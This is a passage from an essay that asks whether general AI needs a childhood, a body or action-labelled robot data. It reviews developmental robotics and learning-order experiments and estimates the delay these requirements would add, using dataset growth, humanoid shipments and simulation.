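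The iCub came out of RobotCub, a European project that ran from September 2004 to January 2010 on €8.5 million of funding. *iCub*, a paper on the robot's design, gives the ultimate aim as a robot child with the cognitive abilities of a two-and-a-half-year-old. RobotCub's *Final Activity Report* (2010) makes a very strong form of the development claim, calling development "the only possible solution" to the problem of how a system acquires its knowledge. By the end of the project, the iCub could coordinate its eyes and hands, grasp light objects, crawl and sit up. The team had also drawn up a detailed plan based on how infants develop, but the report says it would be "preposterous" to claim they had finished implementing it. The robot was a success as a research tool, and the Italian Institute of Technology counts more than 30 of them in laboratories in Europe, the United States, Korea and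 Japan.

Neither project tested the development claim well, because neither team raised a single robot from an immature start. At MIT, researchers worked on separate abilities at the same time, and Brooks and Stein expected some of the pieces to be incompatible. The RobotCub team spent more than half of the project designing the robot. Computers were also very weak; Cog's first brain could have up to 256 processors, each running at 16 megahertz. The modest results could therefore be due to the hardware rather than the idea. Still, advocates can't cite either robot as a success for development, and most of the robots that now fold laundry come from the inverted method that Bakshi describes.

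### Does the order of experience matter?

The best-known evidence that the order of learning matters for machines is an experiment by the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman (1993), who trained small neural networks to predict the next word in sentences from a simplified language. In a sentence such as "boys who chase the dog run", the network has to remember "boys" in order to expect "run" rather than "runs". Networks trained on simple and complex sentences together from the beginning failed, but networks that saw the simple sentences first succeeded. Networks also succeeded on the full mixture when Elman cleared their short-term memory every few words and gradually lengthened the interval, imitating a maturing brain. Elman concluded that learning some complex things may depend on "starting small".

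Rohde and Plaut (1999), in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, could not replicate this. Their networks learned a similar language well from the full mixture. When they made the language more realistic by limiting which nouns could go with which verbs, networks that started small did worse than those that didn't. They suspected that Elman's networks had failed because their initial weights were too close to zero. They thought a network learns short, simple patterns before long ones anyway, so it doesn't need simplified input. The evidence from people is also mixed, although in some experiments adults learn artificial grammars better when the examples start short and get longer.

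The BabyLM challenge, a competition that began in 2023, tested the idea on real language. Entrants train a language model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The larger limit is roughly what a child has heard by early adolescence. Many of the first entrants used a curriculum, sorting the text from easy to hard, for instance by sentence length or word rarity. The organisers, Alex Warstadt and colleagues, reported that most of these curricula helped little or not at all. The winners of the first two rounds instead changed the network's design or what it had to predict.

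Text leaves out much of what changes during infancy, so video may be a fairer test. In a 2024 study, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at various times between the ages of 6 and 25 months, along with transcripts of what people said nearby. The network matched a word to the correct picture out of four 62% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It thus learned some word meanings from a small sample of one child's experience. However, the researchers showed it the moments in shuffled order and many times over, so the study bears on the data claim but provides little evidence about development.

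In 2023, Saber Sheybani and colleagues directly tested whether the order of training matters. They sorted head-camera video by the age of the infants who wore the cameras, then trained networks on the age groups in different orders. Networks that started with the youngest infants' video learned the most useful visual representations. This is the best evidence I expect an advocate to cite, but the explanation for the result weakens it.

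The youngest infants' video seems to help because it changes slowly and shows simple scenes, and an engineer could choose video like that from other sources. Later in 2024, Bria Long and colleagues released BabyView, almost 500 hours of video from cameras worn by young children. Models improved as they were trained on more of it, but they still did worse than models trained on curated datasets, especially at vision.

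Smith and Gasser's reply to most of these experiments is that a baby's own growing abilities, not a teacher, set the order of its experiences. A researcher who sorts sentences by length is not reproducing that. The criticism is fair, but it leaves the order premise with little evidence from machines. So far, order appears to affect how efficiently a network learns. Developers of large models use this effect, often saving their best text for the last part of pretraining, although children do not learn in that order.

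### Does the learner have to start immature?

Every neural network that starts from random weights is immature in the sense that it has learned nothing. The premise therefore adds a requirement only if the learner must also begin with poor senses, a short memory or a limited body.

Supporters of this claim can point to critical periods, early stages of life when experience has effects that later experience can't fully undo. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that closing one of a kitten's eyes for its first few months left it almost blind in that eye, even though the eye was healthy. Doing the same to an adult cat had little effect. Abilities can also develop too early. Smith and Gasser cite experiments in which opening kittens' eyes early disrupted the development of their sense of smell. In other experiments they cite, changing the order in which owls' hearing and sight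 developed left the owls worse at locating things by either sense.

Artificial networks can have critical periods too. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2019), Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto trained networks to classify blurred pictures and later switched to sharp ones. Networks that switched early recovered, but those that switched late remained less accurate even after a lot more training. Starting with upside-down pictures did much less lasting harm.

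These results show that a bad start can do permanent damage, but the premise requires that a limited start be an advantage. Lukas Vogelsang and colleagues found some evidence for this in 2018. A network that learned to recognise blurry faces before sharp ones coped better with different amounts of blur than a network that saw only sharp faces. They suggested that newborns' poor eyesight may help them in the same way. Blur did harm in another experiment, and the difference probably depends on how long the blur lasted and what the researchers measured.

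Language models seem to lack the critical period that people have for language. Ionut Constantinescu and colleagues trained models on one language and then another, and found that a late start did not make the second language harder to learn. To imitate the human pattern, they had to make the model less flexible partway through training. If language models do lack a critical period, then only some brains and networks have one, and a machine could become generally intelligent without it.

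### Does the history have to be continuous?

People go on learning for decades and keep much of what they learned before. This is difficult for neural networks because of *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on something new overwrites something old, and *loss of plasticity*, in which a network gradually becomes unable to learn anything new. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues demonstrated loss of plasticity in *Nature* in 2024 by training a network to tell two kinds of picture apart, then another two, and so on through thousands of pairs. Its accuracy reached 89% on early pairs but fell to about 77% by the 2,000th, roughly the accuracy of a far simpler linear network. Resetting a few of the least-used units from time to time largely prevented the decline.

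Both problems make it harder to give a machine a developmental history, but neither is a reason to think it needs one. Developers usually avoid them by training on a mixture of old and new data, so that nothing is missing from training for long. This method is close to the opposite of a continuous history, and it has produced the most capable systems so far.

The ability to keep learning is different from having a continuous past. A consultant who forgets every client by the next morning has a serious problem, however normal their childhood was. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero for storing long-term memories for a similar reason, and in 2026 Bakshi still listed the gap between one-time training and human learning, in which new knowledge changes the meaning of the old. Software agents partly compensate by writing notes and rereading them later. This is often enough for a day's programming,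 but may not be enough to learn a profession over several years. If AGI does require continual learning, researchers may need time to work out how to provide it, but a model with no childhood could still meet that requirement.

### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson described a case that separates the two versions of the development claim. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby, and by coincidence rearranges the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This "Swampman" greets Davidson's friends by name, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson nevertheless thought that Swampman could not recognise these friends, because he had never met them. He also thought that Swampman would have no thoughts and mean nothing by his words, because he had never learned the words by dealing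 with the things they refer to.

Many philosophers disagree with Davidson about Swampman's thoughts, but his abilities are not in dispute:

1. Chance aside, what a system does next depends on its present state and on what happens to it.
2. Swampman's state is exactly the same as Davidson's.
3. In the same circumstances, Swampman would therefore do whatever Davidson would have done.
4. So a history can affect ability only through the state it leaves behind.

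This argument doesn't refute the constitutive version, but that version no longer affects estimates of when AGI will arrive, because a machine without the required developmental history could still do every desk job.

The causal version also survives, because Swampman reaches the right state by coincidence, and anyone building an AGI would still need a process that produces it. An advocate of the causal version has to show that only a childhood could produce that state, and the experiments on order, immaturity and continuity fall far short of showing this.

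Step 4 also means that copies of a raised machine would need no childhood of their own, just as copies of a network that learned through a body would need no body. A company that wanted many machine lawyers would have to raise only one, so the length of a childhood would delay the first AGI but not later ones. The company could also save the machine at an early stage and try several educations from that point, which would make Turing's trial and error much less work.

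Someone who holds the constitutive version might object that the copies were never children. Bakshi lists "continuity of identity" as a separate requirement for general intelligence, and contrasts a persistent entity with a system that people can copy and reset. But unlike Swampman, a copied network gets its state from a real history through an ordinary chain of causes, so Davidson's reason for denying that Swampman means anything would not clearly apply to it.

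### Growing up among people

Although the inversion argument favours embodiment, Bakshi concludes that the strong claim, that a disembodied system can't achieve general intelligence, "goes beyond the available evidence". Bakshi does argue that bodily grounding provides cognitive structures that training on language alone cannot. Part of the difficulty is that humans are the only example of general intelligence we can study, so it is hard to tell which parts of our history were essential and which were accidental. The same caution seems right for the developmental claim, because the best results there are small gains in small networks.

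The best reply is that these experiments left out other people, the most important part of a childhood. Parents watch what a baby does and respond to it, rather than following a fixed curriculum. Smith and Gasser describe how parents copy their babies' sounds, which encourages the babies to repeat and refine them, and how one parent demonstrated a toy tape measure by stretching out the word "pull" for as long as the tape was moving. No collection of text or video adjusts to the learner in this way. Collins similarly holds that a machine would have to join a society. Bakshi adds that current systems have access to the products of human culture but take no part in creating it. A model can read every judgment a court has published without ever having argued a case or had a later court reject its reasoning.

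If this is right, models should be bad at understanding people, because nobody raised them. Bakshi reviews mixed evidence. In 2024, versions of GPT-4 matched or beat people on most tests of inferring what others believe and intend, but another study found that models did much worse when researchers reworded the questions to trip them up. Those models are now several generations old. It is also harder to claim that AI systems take no part in creating culture now that they have begun solving famous open problems in mathematics, because researchers can learn from the solutions and build on them. Bakshi accepts that it is harder to show that intelligence requires taking part in culture than to show that it requires culture's products.

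The reply also leaves little of the case for a body, because a parent provides attention, correction and conversation, and a machine could receive all of these through a screen. A program that developed through conversation with patient teachers would satisfy this version of the development claim without a body. It would still need the teachers, though, and they can only talk at human speed.

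## How a requirement becomes a delay, and how long the data would take

A slow requirement, such as the need for patient teachers who talk at human speed, delays AGI only if everything else is ready sooner. To work out the delay, we compare the date when developers could meet the requirement with the baseline date, when AGI would arrive if it needed no body.

### When the times overlap and when they add

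Suppose a stew takes an hour and rice takes 20 minutes. Cooking the rice while the stew cooks causes no delay, but starting it only when the stew is ready delays dinner by 20 minutes.

The same arithmetic applies to AGI. If developers work on the requirement alongside everything else, then:

AGI date = the later of the baseline date and the date they meet the requirement

The delay is zero if they meet the requirement before the baseline date. If they instead scale up bodiless models until progress stalls, and only then start on the requirement, the times add:

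AGI date = the date scaling stalls + the time the requirement takes

Two forecasts from November 2026 can serve as baselines. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. That is a higher standard than AGI, so his forecast would imply AGI by 2030 at the latest. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). If full automation includes manual work, Erdil's date already allows for some of the wait for robots, and adding a delay for embodiment would count part of that wait twice. Still, as round numbers, 2030 and 2040 cover much of the current disagreement.

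The table combines them with two requirements, one that developers could meet in 6 years and another that would take 24. If work starts at the end of 2026, developers could meet them in 2032 and 2050. In the last column, scaling stalls on the baseline date and work on the requirement starts then.

| Baseline | Earliest date for the requirement | AGI if the work overlaps | AGI if the work waits |
|---|---|---|---|
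| 2030 | 2032 | 2032 (2 years late) | 2036 (6 years late) |
| 2030 | 2050 | 2050 (20 years late) | 2054 (24 years late) |
| 2040 | 2032 | 2040 (no delay) | 2046 (6 years late) |
| 2040 | 2050 | 2050 (10 years late) | 2064 (24 years late) |

People who agree about what AGI needs can therefore disagree about the delay, because they differ on when AGI would arrive if it didn't need a body. Someone who thinks AGI is otherwise far away should expect the need for a body to add less delay than someone who thinks it is close.

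Uncertainty about the dates makes the expected delay longer than the gap between the average dates. Suppose the baseline is equally likely to be 2030 or 2040, and developers will certainly meet the requirement in 2035. AGI arrives five years late if the baseline is 2030 and on schedule if it is 2040. The expected delay is therefore two and a half years, even though the average baseline is also 2035.

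### What AI researchers could speed up

Patel's date is so early because he expects AI to take over AI research and compress many years of progress into one. If that happens before developers have met an embodiment requirement, the same AI researchers could work on the requirement too. They would speed up only the part of it that consists of research:

time remaining = years of research ÷ speed-up + years that depend on the clock

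In one hypothetical case, developers in 2030 still need ten years of research and another ten of building devices and recording people, so without a speed-up they would meet the requirement in 2050. Erdil describes the scenario he and Patel disagree about as something like ten years of progress in six months, a 20-fold speed-up. If research sped up that much in 2030, it would take half a year, but the building and recording would still take ten years, and AGI would arrive in mid-2040. If all 20 years were research, AGI would arrive in 2031.

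Erdil gives such a speed-up only a 10–20% chance over the next three years. His opponent in the debate, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, puts it above 50%. They disagree partly about data, because the scenario assumes that AI researchers make enormous progress with fixed computing power and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Kokotajlo expects AI's need for so much data to "melt away relatively quickly" once progress accelerates. If he is right, research would also shorten the part of the delay spent recording data in real time, because fewer hours of recording would be needed.

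Some evidence suggests that research can substitute for data collection. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) describes a study he commissioned of the text datasets and network designs that developers used from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs, and the data had improved mainly through better filtering and better methods of generating synthetic text. Machine learning researchers do this work, and AI could take it over. AI can also label data. To annotate 100,000 hours of recorded hand movements, the electronics company Xiaomi (2026) used a model that processes images and text to describe what changed in each clip.

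Patel argues that a system could do this research without general intelligence, though an advocate of embodiment might disagree. He calls GPT-6 narrow because it can solve famous mathematical problems but cannot edit his videos. He expects similarly narrow systems that are good at AI research to produce more general ones.

Recording is harder to speed up, because an hour of somebody folding laundry takes an hour to record, but a thousand people can record a thousand hours in that time. The data claim requires a total number of hours, which anyone can contribute to, so it is much easier to satisfy quickly than a claim that one learner must live through the hours in sequence.

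### If ordinary video is enough

The weak version of the data claim asks only for ordinary video. The roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, puts the video on YouTube at about 35,000 years. A person who is awake for 15 hours a day has about 98,550 waking hours by the age of 18, so:

35,000 years × 8,760 hours = 307 million hours, or about 3,100 childhoods

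Goldberg's total is probably too low. At the upload rate LeCun uses, people add about 32,000 years of video every year. Much of this video is useless for learning how the world works, but even 1% of Goldberg's total would be about 31 childhoods.

That leaves the search for a better learning method, which AI researchers could speed up. If they find one before the baseline date, the delay is zero. But if the method needs an idea that nobody has had yet, we can't predict when it will arrive by counting hours.

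Some robotics results suggest that existing methods can already learn a lot from ordinary video. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter robot model that started as a general model of video, images and audio. The company then trained it to predict actions along with video. It set a new record on RoboLab-120, a robotics benchmark, with less than half the parameters of the best previous open model. It needed some action data, but only after most of the learning was over.

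### The 100,000-year data gap

The strong version of the claim requires action-labelled data, which is much scarcer. Goldberg's editorial contains the best-known estimate of this scarcity. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model. The largest robot dataset reported by August 2025 held about one year of recordings, which many people and robots working in parallel took just under a year to collect. At that rate, collecting a dataset comparable to ChatGPT's would take 100,000 years.

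Goldberg doubted two shortcuts, ordinary video and simulation. Video doesn't record exact finger movements, and he thought that recovering them from flat images would remain unsolved for the foreseeable future. Simulators supply perfect action labels and work well for robots that fly or walk, but they are unreliable for handling objects. Grip depends on tiny deformations and changes in friction, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. He proposed using conventional engineering to help robots do narrow paid jobs, such as sorting parcels, and recording data as they work.

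Simulation has improved since then. Docca (2026), writing for the chipmaker NVIDIA in *Practice Makes Precise*, reports that researchers now use it to teach robots to align gears, connect cables and assemble small parts. NVIDIA sells simulation tools, so it has an interest in saying this. But if the skills carry over to physical robots widely enough, recorded hours would no longer be the limit.

The 100,000 years are the total length of the recordings, or 876 million hours, not the time needed to collect them. If each person recorded full-time, for 2,000 hours a year, 438,000 people would produce that much in one year. At an assumed $20 an hour, their wages would come to about $17.5 billion. That is a lot of money for robot data, but it means that closing the gap depends more on spending and organisation than on waiting.

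### How many doublings?

Companies will not hire 438,000 people tomorrow, so a more realistic estimate asks how quickly datasets are growing. If they grow by a constant factor, then:

time = doublings needed × doubling time

The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target to the current amount. In November 2025, *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from the robotics company Generalist, reported 270,000 hours of people and machines handling objects. In April 2026, the company reported more than 500,000 hours. Growing from 500,000 to 876 million hours is a factor of 1,752, or about 10.8 doublings.

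| Growth after April 2026 | Time needed | Target reached |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, at 46,000 hours a month | about 1,600 years | about the year 3600 |
| Doubling every year | 11 years | early 2037 |
| Doubling every 5.6 months, the pace between the two reports | 5 years | spring 2031 |

In November 2025 Generalist said that it was adding over 10,000 hours of data a week and accelerating. Its two reports imply that it added about 10,600 hours a week over the next five months, which is almost exactly what steady collection would have produced. Two reports from one company are too few to establish a trend, and these don't favour exponential growth. They are compatible with a wait of five years if collection grows exponentially, or 1,600 years if it stays steady.

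Newer datasets make exponential growth more plausible, at least for the field as a whole. In August 2026, Dyna Robotics (2026) announced a model trained on over a million hours of video from cameras that people wore, and described a path to 10 million. In November, NVIDIA released a tenth of its million-hour collection, which pairs video with continuous tracking of the wearer's head and hands (O'Shei, 2026, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*). The largest reported collection grew from 270,000 hours to about a million within a year, doubling roughly every six months. Another 9.8 doublings at that pace would take about five years, until late 2031.

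Smaller collections have grown even faster. *DreamDojo* (2026), a paper from February, called its 44,000 hours of first-person video the largest dataset yet for training a world model. Six months later, Dyna's dataset was more than 20 times as large. NVIDIA (2026) trained a robot model on just over 20,000 hours of human video in April, and its successor, GR00T 2, used about 403,000 hours in November. Such growth is typical of companies catching up from almost nothing, and it would be unreasonable to assume it will continue for a decade.

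Datasets for language models have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, according to an Epoch AI finding cited in *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026). But as Potter points out, those developers could draw on an enormous stock of existing text, and no such stock of robot data exists. Somebody has to record each new hour. If robot data doubled every six months, the last doubling alone would require 438 million new hours in half a year, or about 438,000 people recording full-time. That might be possible if workers in kitchens and warehouses wore cameras while doing their jobs, but it would be much harder if each of them had to operate a robot.

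### What counts as action-labelled

The million-hour collections contain recordings of people, not robots. If only recordings of robots count, the industry is much further behind.

| Date | Source | Recordings of people | Recordings of robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Largest robot dataset known to Goldberg | – | about 8,800 hours |
| April 2026 | Generalist | over 500,000 hours | none in pretraining |
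| July 2026 | Xiaomi | 100,000 hours | over 7,200 hours of its own |
| August 2026 | Dyna Robotics | over 1 million hours | none in pretraining |
| November 2026 | NVIDIA's GR00T 2 | about 413,000 hours | about 23,500 hours |

The figures for GR00T 2 come from 易 (2026), in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. Its robot recordings were all *teleoperated*, meaning that a person steered the robot through each task. Going from 23,500 hours to 876 million takes 15.2 doublings instead of 9.8. Between Goldberg's figure and NVIDIA's, the largest general collection doubled about every ten months, and at that pace the target is 13 years away, in late 2039. With the 2030 baseline, then, insisting on robot recordings lengthens the delay from about one year to about nine. (Goldberg's own company, Ambi Robotics, had recorded 22 years of robot data by 2025, or 193,000 hours, but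 nearly all of it shows robots sorting parcels.)

Teleoperation data grows slowly, Potter explains, because collecting it takes a robot as well as a person, the controls are clumsy, and the operator often can't feel what the robot is touching. Only a fraction of the recordings are useful. However, teleoperation recordings match what the robot's own motors can do. Recordings of people are cheaper and show more fluent movement, but as O'Shei notes, they don't capture the forces at each joint, the sense of touch or the limits of any particular gripper. Hand tracking helps because engineers can use it to translate the path of a human hand into a path for a robot hand.

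### Do recordings of people transfer to robots?

Recordings of people working have so far transferred to robots surprisingly well. Generalist first trained its GEN-1 model without any robot data, using recordings from cheap devices that people wore while they worked, and then gave it about one hour of robot data for each task. GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time on average across a set of simple tasks, compared with 64% for the previous model, GEN-0, and 19% for models trained from scratch on each task without the human recordings. It folded T-shirts 86 times in a row and packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without anyone stepping in. Generalist says that some other tasks fell short of 99%.

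The comparison with models trained from scratch is good evidence that human recordings help. The jump from 64% to 99% is weaker evidence about the effect of data, because Generalist's dataset less than doubled between the two models and the company also used more computing power, better training methods and practice on the robot.

NVIDIA tested the amount of data more directly. 易 reports that increasing the human video in GR00T 2's training raised its average progress on 72 physical robot tasks from 50% to 70%. A robot trained on human demonstrations of a chemistry task, but no robot demonstrations of it, placed and wetted the filter paper in a funnel 65% of the time. It still needed some general data about its own movements. Adapting a model to a new robot may take little data. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) reports that a model adapted to a new robot with 30 minutes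 of unstructured play.

Ordinary video seems to help for a related reason. In one experiment, Dyna's researchers kept the action-labelled human data at 50,000 hours and added up to 50,000 hours of unlabelled video. The model's errors in predicting robot movements it had never seen fell by about two-thirds, but its errors in predicting human movements didn't fall. Apparently the extra video taught the model something about objects that applies whatever body handles them. If this holds more widely, the difference between the weak and strong versions of the data claim matters less than Goldberg's figures suggest, because a modest amount of labelled data could make a much larger amount of unlabelled video useful.

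These are mostly companies' tests of their own products, on robots working at a table or a bench. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) sorts 21 systems and methods by what different robots can share and what work remains on each new robot. It warns that a high success rate doesn't show that a robot can run continuously if nobody has made clear how it stops and recovers, and this warning applies to all of these tests.

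Even so, the robot-specific part looks manageable. Xiaomi's model reached 75% success on four new tasks with an average of under 10 hours of robot demonstrations per task, while an older model given the same amount reached 40%. At 10 hours each, 10,000 tasks would take 100,000 hours of demonstrations. Generalist collects that many hours of human data in just over two months.

### How much data is enough?

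Goldberg's target of 876 million hours rests on two assumptions that aren't obviously true: that a robot needs as much data as a language model, and that reading time is the right way to compare them. By LeCun's byte count, which has its own problems, 12,500 hours of seeing would match all the text a large language model trains on. That is about 1/70,000 of Goldberg's target, and Xiaomi and others passed it long ago. A person becomes a competent adult with about 100,000 waking hours of experience, although some of that competence comes from evolution.

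Experiments that vary the amount of data are a better guide. Generalist found that a model's error on a new task falls with the amount of pretraining data, D, according to a power law:

error = (*D*c ÷ *D*)^α

Here *D*c and α are constants that researchers fit to the results. Each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage. Dyna found the same pattern when it trained models on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million hours. On robot movements that the models had never seen, α was about 0.07, so each doubling cut the error by about 5%. If the curve continued to Goldberg's target, nearly 900 times as much data would cut the error by only another 38%.

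Small reductions in error can still produce large changes in what a robot can do. topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* describes how Dyna's models then practised 14 tasks on robots. Turning the key of a lockbox never worked with up to 100,000 hours of human video, but worked 90% of the time with a million. Nobody looking at the first three results would have predicted the fourth. The average score on the 14 tasks rose more steadily:

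| Hours of human video | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 28% |
| 100,000 | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 53% |

That is about 11 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Extending the line to 100% gives roughly 19 billion hours, over 20 times Goldberg's target. So if only the quantity of data increased, robots might need more data than language models do.

But the volume of data may matter less than its quality and diversity, as Generalist concluded after comparing eight pretraining datasets. Newer models also need fewer demonstrations. In tests on 50 tasks that the robot had never done, GR00T 2 succeeded 40% of the time with no demonstrations and 95% of the time after five, which took less than three minutes to record. Generalist's GEN-1.5 attempts a new task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, without any retraining, according to 极客公园's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*. A robot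 can't learn to grasp from a few seconds of demonstration, so the model must mostly use the demonstration to choose among abilities it already has.

General-purpose models raise more doubt about whether robots need a dataset this large. In July 2026 Xiaomi's model had the best result on the simulated benchmark RoboDojo, with an average success rate of 13.9%. 易 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo's two-armed tasks in November. The two scores may not cover the same tasks, but the difference is large, and Claude is not a specialised robot model. Speed is still a problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on RoboLab-120 but took about 18.6 seconds for each decision, compared with about an eighth of a second for the fast version of GR00T 2. That is too slow to catch a falling glass, but a shortage of recordings is not the cause.

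Fortunately, the estimate of when AGI would arrive doesn't depend very heavily on the right target. Under exponential growth, a target ten times larger needs only 3.3 more doublings. Starting from a million hours in November 2026, the dates are:

| Target | Doubling every six months | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million hours | 2028 | 2030 |
| 876 million hours (Goldberg) | 2031 | 2036 |
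| 8.76 billion hours (ten times Goldberg) | 2033 | 2040 |

The delay ranges from zero to ten years against the 2030 baseline, and none of these combinations delays AGI past the 2040 baseline. Training would add some time after the data is collected. Generalist's computers could process 6.85 years of experience per day in 2025, so a single pass through 100,000 years of data would have taken them 40 years, but a company can shorten that by buying more computers.

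The delay would last centuries only if data collection stayed near its present rate even while a shortage of data was holding up AGI. Companies would have little reason to let that happen, since they could spend more to get more recordings. The dates in the table also rest on an assumption that strongly favors the data claim. Goldberg was estimating what a general-purpose robot needs, so applying his figure to AGI assumes that desk work takes as much physical data as housework.

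## How long interaction and a machine childhood would take

Recordings can be stockpiled, so video of someone threading a needle in 2026 can still train a model in 2032. Interaction is harder to stockpile because the learner itself has to act, which means practice can't start until the learner exists. The resulting data also goes out of date as the learner improves, because it stops making its old mistakes and needs practice with its new ones. A machine childhood is harder still to stockpile, because a single learner has to go through all of its experiences in order.

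### Dividing the hours among bodies

For interaction, the calculation is:

clock time = hours of experience needed ÷ (number of bodies × speed factor × hours of use)

The speed factor is the number of hours of experience a learner gets per hour of clock time, which is 1 for a physical body. If hours of use are per day, the answer is in days. Suppose the learner needs 876 million hours, the size of Goldberg's data gap, and 100,000 robots practise for 20 hours a day, with four hours off for charging and repairs:

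876 million ÷ (100,000 × 1 × 20) = 438 days, or about 1.2 years

With 1,000 robots, it would take about 120 years.

This assumes that one network can learn from every body at once. Engineers can arrange that by running a copy of the network in each robot, training on the copies' pooled experience, and sending the improved weights back to all of them. The arguments for interaction don't require the experience to come from a single body, although no animal learns this way and a strict advocate could say that only single-body experience counts. If a copy drops a glass, the original would have dropped it too, so the original can learn from the accident.

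### Building the fleet

Nobody has 100,000 robots practising yet, so the delay also includes the time to build them. About 16,000 humanoid robots were installed in 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. Manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). They shipped over 16,000 more in the third quarter, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the total for the two years will be about 70,000.

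These counts are rough. A Chinese industry body claims that China alone shipped more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of the year, but it didn't disclose how it counted them (Liao, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*).

The robots would not be especially expensive by the standards of the AI industry. Liao reports that the manufacturer UBTECH earned about 820 million yuan from 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, or roughly $114,000 each. AgiBot, the market leader, shipped 9,700 robots in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of nearly $300 million, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That is at most $31,000 each. At these prices, 100,000 robots would cost between $3 billion and $11 billion before repairs. Paying people to record the same number of hours would cost $17.5 billion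 in wages.

Forecasters expect humanoid robot shipments to grow rapidly. IDC (2026) predicts shipments of more than 510,000 humanoids by 2030. The Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects annual shipments of 446,000 in China alone by then, excluding robots that companies build for their own use. Fortune (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm Omdia that annual shipments could pass a million by the early 2030s.

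Tesla's plans are more ambitious. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla was building several hundred of its Optimus humanoids a week by August and eventually wants to build about 20,000 a week, enough to make 100,000 in five weeks. Elon Musk now expects large-scale production around the end of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*, but his production dates have often slipped and the robots' hands keep breaking.

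Most existing robots aren't spending 20 hours a day learning. According to Counterpoint Research, over 60% of the humanoids shipped in early 2026 went to entertainment, research and data production. Lambert reports that Tesla uses most of its own humanoids for testing, training and data collection, which is closer to what the interaction claim requires. The number of robots practising therefore matters more than the total number. The table assumes 70,000 humanoids at the end of 2026, with annual shipments growing steadily to 500,000 in 2030 and then levelling off. It also assumes that no robot wears out.

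| Share of all humanoids practising 20 hours a day | 876 million hours reached |
|---|---|
| All of them | start of 2028 |
| One in ten | mid-2030 |
| One in a hundred | mid-2035 |

With the 2030 baseline, only the last row implies a delay of more than a few months. Growth could still fall short of the forecasts. Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, warns that production is outpacing proven demand, and manufacturers won't keep building robots that nobody can use profitably. But a company that believed it needed robots to reach AGI would buy them.

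### What simulation changes

In simulation, the speed factor can be far greater than 1. In 2019 OpenAI trained a network to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube with a robotic hand, using about 13,000 years of simulated experience gathered over several months, which is a speed factor in the tens of thousands. The 100,000 years in Goldberg's gap are less than eight times as much, so a company with enough computers could simulate that much experience fairly quickly.

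Skills learned in simulation tend to work less well on a physical robot, a problem called the sim-to-real gap. OpenAI tried to narrow this gap for a robot hand that solves a Rubik's Cube by constantly varying the simulated cube's size, friction and gravity, so that the physical world would look like one more variation. The physical hand still solved only 60% of moderately scrambled cubes and 20% of the hardest ones.

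Running a simulator faster doesn't make up for its errors. If the simulator gets friction wrong, the learner perfects a grip that works only in the simulator, and extra practice makes it better at the wrong thing. Speed would largely close the gap if simulated hours were just less useful than physical ones. Even if a simulated hour taught only a hundredth as much as a physical hour, a learner at a speed factor of 10,000 would still get the equivalent of 100 physical hours for every hour on the clock.

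Simulated practice has worked best for walking and flying. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues trained thousands of simulated four-legged robots in parallel on one graphics processor. The robots learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in about 20, and the resulting controller also worked on a physical robot. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues reported that Swift, a racing drone system trained in simulation, won 15 of 25 physical races against three human champions. They used data from physical flights to correct the simulator. Human pilots could often recover from a crash, but Swift could not because it had not been trained to.

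Simulation works well for walking and flying because a robot can keep correcting small errors as it moves. Handling objects is harder to simulate, as Goldberg warned. By November 2026 NVIDIA's simulation tools could model cables, cloth and hands with many joints, according to Docca. The company MicroAGI was using them to teach a robot arm to swap Ethernet cables. Its AI agents build a simulated copy of the workspace and adjust it to match the real one. A robot model already trained on recordings then practises in the copy.

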